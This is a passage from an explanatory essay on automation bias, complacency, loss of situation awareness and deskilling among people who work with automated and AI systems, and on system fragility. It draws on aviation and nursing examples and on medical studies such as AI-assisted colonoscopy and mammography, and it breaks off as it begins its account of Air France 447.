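| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
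| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The students were better off with it if every mistake does equal harm, but worse off if a mistake on one of those twelve does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on an ordinary event. In a cockpit or on a ward, the ratio could easily be higher, because the events an aid misses may include the strange and dangerous ones.

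The students with the aid over-relied on it even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. This suggests that over-reliance is not simply too much trust. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. The attention that students saved by using the aid brought them little benefit, since their tracking was no better than that of students without it and they found the work just as difficult.

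### Crews and individuals

Skitka tested whether a second person helps catch what one person misses. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the other 96 worked in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot shared the monitoring and did two-digit multiplication to stand in for a real co-pilot's other work.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions over the whole experiment. Crews did no better than individuals on either measure, and the published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), describes the two groups as equally likely to make both kinds of error.

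The crews did surprisingly poorly. If each member independently missed 31% of unannounced events, the experiment's average (1.85 out of six), both would miss the same event only about 9.5% of the time, or 0.57 events out of six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, a gap between 1.85 and 0.57 would have been obvious, so either the two members' lapses weren't independent or the co-pilots saw things and failed to get the pilots to act. A smaller benefit, say half an event per crew, could have gone undetected in an experiment of this size.

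One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. An aid may make this worse, since each crew member can assume that the other person or the machine is watching.

The co-pilots were also busy with arithmetic, and these students lacked the training airlines give their crews in challenging each other. A companion study at NASA Ames put pilots in a simulator in crews of two, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem there. But that study had no pilots flying alone, so we can't tell from it how much the second pilot helped, and the evidence that crews do no better than individuals comes from students.

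Telling participants that they must verify the aid's directives had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong directives followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. This may be because a wrong directive gives a person something to check, while an event that the aid misses comes with no prompt.

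### When skipping a check is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. A person with several tasks ought to check rarely on the one that rarely goes wrong, and will therefore sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure doesn't prove that the person monitored too little. To prove that, a researcher has to work out how much monitoring would have been right.

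Suppose that checking one output costs 10 units of time and effort, that a check catches half of all errors, and that an error which gets through costs 10,000. If the system makes one error in 100 outputs, a check saves on average

1/100 × 1/2 × 10,000 = 50 units,

which is well worth 10. If it makes one error in 1,000, a check saves only 5 units and costs twice that, so a sensible supervisor skips it. The break-even point is one error in 500.

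The next table gives the average cost per output at four error rates, and the number of errors that get through if the supervisor checks only when checking lowers that cost.

| System's error rate | Cost without a check | Cost with a check | Errors getting through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 in 400 | 25 | 22.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 600 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

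When the system improves from one error in 400 outputs to one in 600, more errors get through because the supervisor has stopped checking. The combined burden of checking and errors still falls, from 22.5 to 16.7 units per output, so nobody in this example has made a mistake. But the reduction comes entirely from dropping the checks, while the harm from errors rises from 12.5 to 16.7 units.

The person who saves the 10 units is often not the person who loses the 10,000. On the ward, the nurse and the hospital save the time and the patient bears the loss. Suppose the nurse bears one hundredth of the harm from an error, in distress or in trouble at work. Even at one error in 100, a check is then worth half a unit to her, although it is worth 50 to everyone together. Nurses plainly care about their patients far more than this calculation assumes, but a manager deciding how many nurses to employ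 has less contact with patients. A hospital that gives each nurse more patients leaves her less time for each check. If it then disciplines a nurse for skipping one, it blames her for a choice that its own staffing made reasonable, which is close to what Moray and Inagaki feared.

Their argument assumes that the supervisor knows the error rate. If a nurse relies on eight scores a night and one in 1,000 is wrong, she'll meet an error about once in 125 nights, and may not recognise it when she does. By a common rule of thumb, if she sees no errors in *n* checks, she can be 95% confident only that the rate of visible errors is below 3/*n*. Because her checks catch just half of the errors, the limit on the true rate is 6/*n*. She would need 3,000 clean checks, more than a year of nights, to be confident that the rate is below the break-even point of one in 500. Few people wait that long, and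 once she stops checking, she will find few errors whatever the true rate is.

The argument also treats every case alike. If an error about one patient would do 100,000 units of harm, checking that patient's case is worth 50 units of effort even when the system errs only once in 1,000 cases. Whether a supervisor who checks rarely is doing the right thing may therefore depend on whether they choose those cases well or at random.

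*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a way to measure monitoring against such a standard. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and calculates which has the lowest. In this model, unlike in the calculation above, the best rate of looking did not depend on the automation's reliability. When the model was applied to earlier data, the evidence for complacency was mixed. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable divided their attention less efficiently than others, but their efficiency improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse.

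Skitka's students seem harder to excuse, because the aid failed on 12 of 100 events and they could check it with a glance. But they received course credit regardless of how well they flew, so even a glance may have been more effort than the outcome was worth to them. Errors often have no real consequences for participants in laboratory studies of over-reliance, which makes these studies a poor guide to how much a pilot with passengers aboard will check. They are better evidence that people tend to save effort when a machine makes that possible. Consistent with this, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check.

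Moray and Inagaki are right that "complacent" is a poor way to judge a person. Aerossurance describes a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. Because the label fits so many cases, it does little to explain any one of them. The word is still useful for describing a measurable shortfall in monitoring, as long as whoever uses it can state how much monitoring would have been right.

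### Wrong advice from medical AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In a 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists at three levels of experience to grade mammograms while seeing an AI system's suggestions. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning.

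Experience evidently didn't reliably protect the radiologists from bad advice. The two figures compare their accuracy with good and bad advice but not without advice, so we can't tell whether they would have done better alone. That depends on how often the system errs. If the same readers would get 75% right unaided, the suggestions would help them on balance as long as fewer than about one in five was wrong, and a screening system that erred that often would be a very bad one. The sharp drop is a reason to worry more about the patients whose scans the system gets wrong than about average accuracy.

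Skitka asked whether people who follow wrong advice fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. An eye-tracking study of mammography suggests that they look less, at least for omission errors. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

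Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. Sánchez includes a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy received diagnostic advice from a language model. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong, and it still misled them. The trial shows that training doesn't eliminate the problem, but it can't show whether training reduces it, because all of the doctors were trained. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence that AI helps doctors find cancers and polyps, because the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs.

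When a doctor and an AI system give the same wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have copied it or made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate these possibilities. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model using difficult case descriptions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random.

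The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). The suggestion was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where it was hidden, and the doctor's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of these (40%). Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors and the assistant making the same mistake independently. The remaining gap of about 17 percentage points could reflect copying, but it was not statistically significant (P = .09), and the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 37 points.

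The same doctors did better overall with the assistant. They listed the right diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, but consultations with it took about 11% longer. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors working without it could not look things up as they normally would. The benefit in an ordinary surgery could be smaller.

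The gain was largest in the hardest quarter of cases. In the easiest quarter, the doctors were 7.7 points less accurate with the assistant. This is consistent with the assistant sometimes leading them to abandon a correct answer, but some decline was likely by chance alone, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined easy cases as those that doctors had got right without help.

### Relying too little

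People can also rely too little on automation. This failure attracts less attention, perhaps because it rarely causes a memorable accident. If a nurse dismisses a correct alarm and the patient recovers anyway, nobody investigates. Sánchez describes a trial in which the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, barely above the 74% scored by doctors without it. Some of the doctors with access may have rejected good answers. Some may have asked poor questions, which is more a failure to use the model well than a failure to trust it.

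*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in the same people. The researchers ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced human players drafted teammates from 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer. The researchers could therefore see when advice had changed a team's answer, for better or worse.

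When a team's first answer was wrong and at least one agent was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 3.9% of the time. When a team's first answer was right, it switched to an agent's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. The first situation arose on about 38% of questions and the second on 42.8%, so teams missed a correct answer roughly twice as often as they gave one up. Both errors were rare, and 81.7% of final answers were correct.

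Teams in the same tournaments showed the opposite tendency, over-reliance, when deciding when to mute an agent. On other questions, the agents could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of a game, but they had to decide before seeing its answer. They muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, earlier in 18%, and at the right time in 9%. Gor and colleagues conclude that over-reliance was more frequent here but usually small, while under-reliance was more severe. Teams that muted too early did so almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty.

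The same players relied slightly too little on answers they could inspect and often relied too long on agents they had to trust in advance. A nurse who reads a score before deciding can inspect the answer first. A programmer who leaves an AI agent to work through the afternoon has to trust it in advance, and the tournament gives some reason to expect that she will be slow to stop it.

The overall rates were low, but teams did worse in some situations. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other agent had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues count this as under-reliance on the correct agent, but it could also be counted as over-reliance on the wrong one. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. The agents' confidence scores were little help when the humans and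 agents disagreed, because choosing by confidence did hardly better than chance.

A quiz makes it relatively easy to learn which agents to trust. Players could soon see which agents were right, whereas a nurse may not find out for days, if ever, whether a score was right. By the later rounds, players choosing between two agents that disagreed had improved from 27% correct to 75%. The question writers also wrote questions to exploit known weaknesses of AI, so the agents, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failed often enough to keep the players alert.

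## Loss of awareness and skill

If the early-warning software crashes at three in the morning, the nurse who has been reading its scores all night has to work out without them which of her eight patients are getting worse. She may have lost track of how each patient is doing. After two years of relying on the scores, she may also have lost some of her ability to judge a patient unaided.

Relying on an automated system can erode both situation awareness and skill. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People can lose it within minutes or hours, but they can largely recover it, as a clinician can by walking round the ward. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a system has been doing it or helping with it. It takes months or years and can't be reversed overnight. Writers often treat the two losses as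 one because either can cause the out-of-the-loop problem, a slow or poor takeover by a person who has been watching a system instead of doing the task.

A simple test would separate loss of awareness from loss of skill. The nurse spends half an hour going round the beds and then says which patients are in danger. If she answers well, she had only lost track of their condition. If she still answers badly, she lacks the skill, though the test can't show whether she ever had it.

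### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, put both losses into one argument about people who run industrial plants. Her paper, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, is only five pages long, and its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator mostly watches the machine and takes over when it can't cope.
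2. The operator usually takes over when something is wrong with the plant. That calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than on an average day.
3. Skills fade without use. Hand control loses its fine timing, and knowledge of how the plant behaves becomes harder to recall. People acquire that knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens.
4. Good decisions depend on an up-to-date mental picture of the plant, which takes time to build.
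5. Nobody can watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and stay effective.
6. Automation therefore takes away the practice and the involvement that a takeover requires.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the plant can do. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on training.

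Steps 3, 4 and 5 are empirical claims about people, and her evidence for them is uneven. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory studies of vigilance. For the mental picture, she cites manual operators' habit of coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. For fading skill, she cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new setting while beginners made it swing around the target. Those studies show how experienced operators differ from beginners, but they compared different people, so they don't show that skill fades. Step 1 is a generalisation about designers, and step 2 is nearly true by definition, although a machine can also hand over because of a trivial fault when conditions are easy.

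Automation can lower a person's accuracy by leaving them only the harder cases or by eroding their skill, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a nurse judges 950 easy cases and 50 hard ones in a year, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. Her overall accuracy is about 94%. If software takes over all the easy cases, her accuracy drops to 70%, even though her skill hasn't changed. Deskilling would be a fall below 70% on the hard cases. Anyone who compares people's accuracy before and after automation therefore has to check that the mix of cases was the same.

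Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had often run plants by hand, and she suspected that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. Some operators seem to have noticed this problem themselves. She knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present.

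### Losing track of the situation

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, and studied what people did after it failed. People with low situation awareness were slower to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, in which people read a decision instead of working it out.

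When automation frees pilots' attention, some of it seems to go to thoughts unrelated to the flight. In a later NASA experiment, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), researchers asked 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator what they were thinking about, roughly every two minutes. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time with the autopilot on, 11.7% when they steered by hand following a computer's cues, and 6.9% when they had only the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more did not make detectably more errors of course, speed or height, so some daydreaming may be harmless while the aircraft is doing what it should.

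Automation can also hide a developing fault, as Bainbridge points out. A controller may correct for the fault's effects, so the operator sees steady readings until the controller can't compensate any further. In some failures, awareness doesn't help. If a reactor fault develops within seconds and without warning, even a fully alert operator is too slow, so the response has to be automatic.

The broadest evidence on awareness comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and other members of the same team summarise it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of a task or moves from supplying information to choosing and carrying out actions. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for a trade-off in which more automation should help while it works but hurt more when it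 fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

The team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
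| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four results are in the direction the trade-off predicts, though the one for workload narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so an engineer can't use the −0.34 to work out how much worse a takeover will be. In some experiments, the researchers counted missed failures and obedience to wrong advice as signs of lost awareness, which makes it less surprising that awareness and performance fell together.

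The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from informing people to choosing actions for them. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured that performance, so the figure is worth following up but weak evidence on its own. If it holds up, it would be a strong reason to let the software estimate a patient's risk and leave the nurse to choose what to do about it.

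Fourteen of the 18 experiments used only students, and in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results carry over to complex work. Three of the other four experiments measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after the automation failed, and it found no effect either.

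Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off on expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The operators ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computer system. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a failure, and it improved their awareness by the experimenters' measure.

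The best objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the computer system kept working, so it would be unsurprising if the system helped operators handle the fault. They add that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values, and that the study had no measure of routine work. In their ratings, the operators did report more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation.

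They are right that this was not a proper test. But an experiment's failure to refute the trade-off isn't evidence that it holds for experienced staff, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. It is reasonable to expect a smaller effect in experts, because someone who has run a plant for ten years can probably regain an understanding of its current state faster than a student who learned the task that morning.

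### What pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade is easiest to examine in pilots, because aviation regulators have long needed to know how quickly people forget how to fly. Casner and colleagues describe a study from 1971 in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots' hand-eye skills had declined surprisingly little, but they were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and doing mental calculations. The rules for American pilots reflect this difference. After almost two years without flying, a pilot can still fly alone in conditions good enough to navigate by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

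Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the steering and navigating. The 16 pilots in the NASA experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. All had trained to fly on basic instruments and to navigate with radio beacons. Only two still practised at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off, and none practised beacon navigation without the flight computer.

The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot, and 23% and 15% of the time in the two hand-flown conditions. These differences were not statistically significant, though with 16 pilots only a large difference would have been. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner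 and colleagues call the skill "reasonably well-retained" and think it could use some practice, which seems fair.

The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that goes with hand-flying. Without the flight computer, nearly all of them could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew the arrival by hand along a route that the computer was tracking, their average miss was under 1,000 feet. A pilot who is more than 4,000 feet from the right altitude has probably lost track of the plan rather than the ability to handle the controls. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

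In this part of the experiment, pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Checking each step the computer takes lets a pilot practise navigation without touching the controls, and a pilot who programs the route and forgets about it misses that practice. Over years, lost awareness could therefore lead to lost skill. However, this is a correlation among only 16 pilots, and conscientious pilots may simply be better at both staying attentive and doing the tasks.

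These findings support Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than her claims about hand control. They don't prove that any pilot got worse, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they became used to automation. The pilots had also spent about a quarter of their careers, well over 4,000 hours on average, in aircraft without a flight computer. They may have been relying on old skills, as Bainbridge described, in which case younger pilots could do worse.

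*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The most direct evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI systems can mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp. Doctors particularly want to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

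In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in a smaller share of unassisted colonoscopies after the centres introduced AI. According to Sánchez, nineteen experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the study that did find a fall, so the two results do not come from rival groups.

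| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with at least 2,000 past colonoscopies | 6 experienced (over 1,000) and 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) |
| Second unassisted measurement | While the doctors were using AI on other days | After they had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with the size estimated during the examination |
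| Unassisted examinations, before and after | 795 and 648 | Experienced: 1,075 and 1,045. Less experienced: 678 and 476 |
| Share with a find, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something afterwards. The timing of the second measurement may matter most. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, so they may have become used to waiting for the AI to mark something. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, and the average examination in their last phase came four to six months after the average one with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect is real but disappears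 once doctors stop using AI.

If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for what happened in Poland. The doctors there still did about 34 unassisted examinations each in the second three months, and it would be odd for people who had done thousands of colonoscopies to lose the ability so quickly. A lapse of attention fits better. According to Lenharo, the Polish team also think that constant exposure to such tools can make people less motivated and less focused without them. The distinction would matter little to a patient examined without AI. Hospitals are also more likely to have AI in only some rooms than to buy it and then take it away, so the Polish study is closer to ordinary practice.

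The outcome measures could also explain part of the difference. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the extra adenomas found with AI were mostly small, many 5 mm or less. If doctors come to depend on AI mainly to find tiny growths, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the effect. On that measure, the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than before it (26.7% with AI, 28.3% before). Perhaps they paid little attention to the AI, in which case using it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

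The Norwegian sample is also smaller than the total of 5,013 examinations suggests, because about a third of them took place with the AI on. The comparison with Poland's experienced doctors rests on six people, three of whom improved and three of whom got worse. The interval around the six doctors' odds ratio includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial therefore makes a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors less likely but can't rule out a moderate one.

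The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%), and afterwards their rate was still 36.3%. The remaining gain mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations, rather than lasting learning. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average initial rates, together did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The same correction increases the experienced doctors' fall from 1.1 to 1.8 points, which chance could still easily explain.

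Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A change in the mix of patients or some other trend could have caused the fall in Poland, although it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. In Norway, the less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and the skill they gained could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI, first during a period when they use it on other days and again after it is withdrawn, and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

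### Skills that never form

People can also fail to learn a skill in the first place if they have an automated system from the start. Lenharo describes a randomised trial of this, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%.

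The quiz covered what the engineers had just had a chance to learn, not a skill they used to have, so this is not deskilling. They did one short task and took the quiz straight afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether they would have caught up with more practice. But the engineers with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which people have to do when they supervise an AI agent that writes it. In 1983, Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a plant if a display presented the information so well that they never had to think about it.

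Learning with AI does not always weaken skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In the first 1,000 unassisted examinations each doctor performed after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend longer looking, about nine minutes compared with eight, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that they had learned to be thorough from frequent alerts.

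This result is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look, because it compares two groups of three doctors, and doctors differ a great deal. Before any of them had used AI, the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had rates ranging from 11.6% to 37.3% on that trial's own measure. A five-point gap could easily come from which three doctors happened to train with the AI.

If both results are real, the type of help may explain why they differ. A box on a screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to decide whether it contains a polyp and soon gets the laboratory result. A coding assistant can supply finished code, so an engineer can complete the task without working out why it runs. This explanation would fit Endsley and Kiris's idea that people lose awareness when they stop working things out for themselves. However, no trial has yet given learners in the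 same job both types of help and tested them later without either.

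## Why closely linked crews and machines can fail together

A nurse who has lost some awareness and some skill can still look after eight patients as long as the early-warning software works. Her losses matter when the software fails, so a ward can run well for years and then have a very bad accident. This is fragility, a tendency to work well in ordinary conditions and collapse abruptly outside them.

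### Fragility and unreliability

An unreliable system fails often. A fragile one may fail rarely, but when it does, it fails badly and all at once.

Suppose a scoring program gives each patient a wrong score on one night in 100, and the errors are independent. On a ward of eight patients, that makes about 29 wrong scores a year, and two fall on the same night only about once a year. A second program makes only 8 errors a year, but all of them fall on one night, when a fault gives every patient a wrong score. A manager comparing error rates would buy the second program, although a nurse who can often make up for one wrong score can't examine eight patients at once.

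In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose asking whether any AI system's performance declines gradually near, and slightly beyond, the limits of the conditions its designers planned for. The same question applies to the team. It is sensible for an autopilot to switch itself off when its data stop making sense, but the pilots then go from watching to flying in an instant.

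### Complexity, tight coupling and room to stretch

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known explanation of such collapses in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He blamed the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in time, supplies or staff.

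Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. A dam is tightly coupled, because water that gets over the top can't be put back, but engineers understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department takes months to reach another, and people fix it in the meantime. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

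He also thought that complexity and tight coupling require an organisation to work in opposite ways. People in a complex system need the freedom to work out what is happening on the spot and improvise, while those in a tightly coupled system need drilled responses that everyone carries out at once. A crew that has only a minute to deal with an unfamiliar fault needs both.

AI agents can make a team more tightly coupled without anyone deciding to do so. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so an error can spread and grow until nobody can tell where it started. Their paper synthesizes other people's research and doesn't measure how often this happens. Links can also shrink an error. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green when a reading is above 50% and red when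 it is below. The light flickers if the reading hovers around 50%, but the flicker goes no further if the next component waits for a clear change before it reacts.

David Woods, who studies how people and machines cope with surprise, argues that every system has limits, so its designers should ask what happens when events exceed them. He calls a system's ability to stretch at that point "graceful extensibility". It depends on someone noticing that spare capacity is running out, and on someone else being able to lend more before it is gone. For example, a nurse with two patients in trouble can borrow a colleague from the next ward if one is free. Automation often pays for itself by cutting the staff who could provide that help.

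### How a backup can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, described several ways that adding a backup to a fragile system can go wrong. The backup may fail from the same cause as the thing it backs up, or start an accident itself. People may relax because someone else is also watching, as Skitka's two-person crews may have done. Managers may also treat the extra safety as a reason to work faster or with fewer staff.

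A safety device can start an accident. In 1966, part of the fuel in the experimental Fermi reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate, which the designers had added as a precaution, came loose and blocked the coolant.

We can calculate when another backup stops being worth adding. Suppose a process goes dangerously wrong 10 times in 1,000 runs, each backup catches 90% of the problems that reach it, and each backup causes an accident of its own once in 2,000 runs.

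| Backups | Problems that get past them | Accidents they start | Total per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.51 |

The first backup makes the team much safer, the second makes it slightly safer, and the third makes it more dangerous. This supports a much weaker conclusion than Lawless's claim that redundancy makes teams perform worse, because the team with no backup is by far the most dangerous. The table also overstates the benefit of backups, because it assumes that they fail independently.

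### The objection from reliable organisations

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations raised the main objection to Perrow. An aircraft carrier's flight deck is complex and tightly coupled, yet the crews that Rochlin and colleagues watched had few accidents. If the crews' habits explain this, a well-run organisation can avoid the accidents that Perrow thought were built into such systems.

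The two views are hard to test against each other. Perrow can reply that the carriers' accidents have yet to happen, and since he never said how rare a normal accident should be, a long safe run can't refute him. His critics can say that any organisation that has an accident wasn't really a high-reliability one. Sagan tried to avoid this problem by looking at near misses. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he found a worrying number in the US nuclear forces, which he took as support for Perrow. But no weapon had gone off by accident, and a defender of the other view can count that as a success.

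A better test would follow many complex, tightly coupled organisations as some adopted the carriers' habits. Perrow would be wrong if their accident rates kept falling towards those of simpler workplaces, and right if the rates fell and then levelled off, with the remaining accidents coming from combinations that nobody could have foreseen. This would take a long time because serious accidents are rare. A cruder test could use accident files, since investigators usually record whether anyone had seen the problem before.

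### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor nearly two years later and described what had happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

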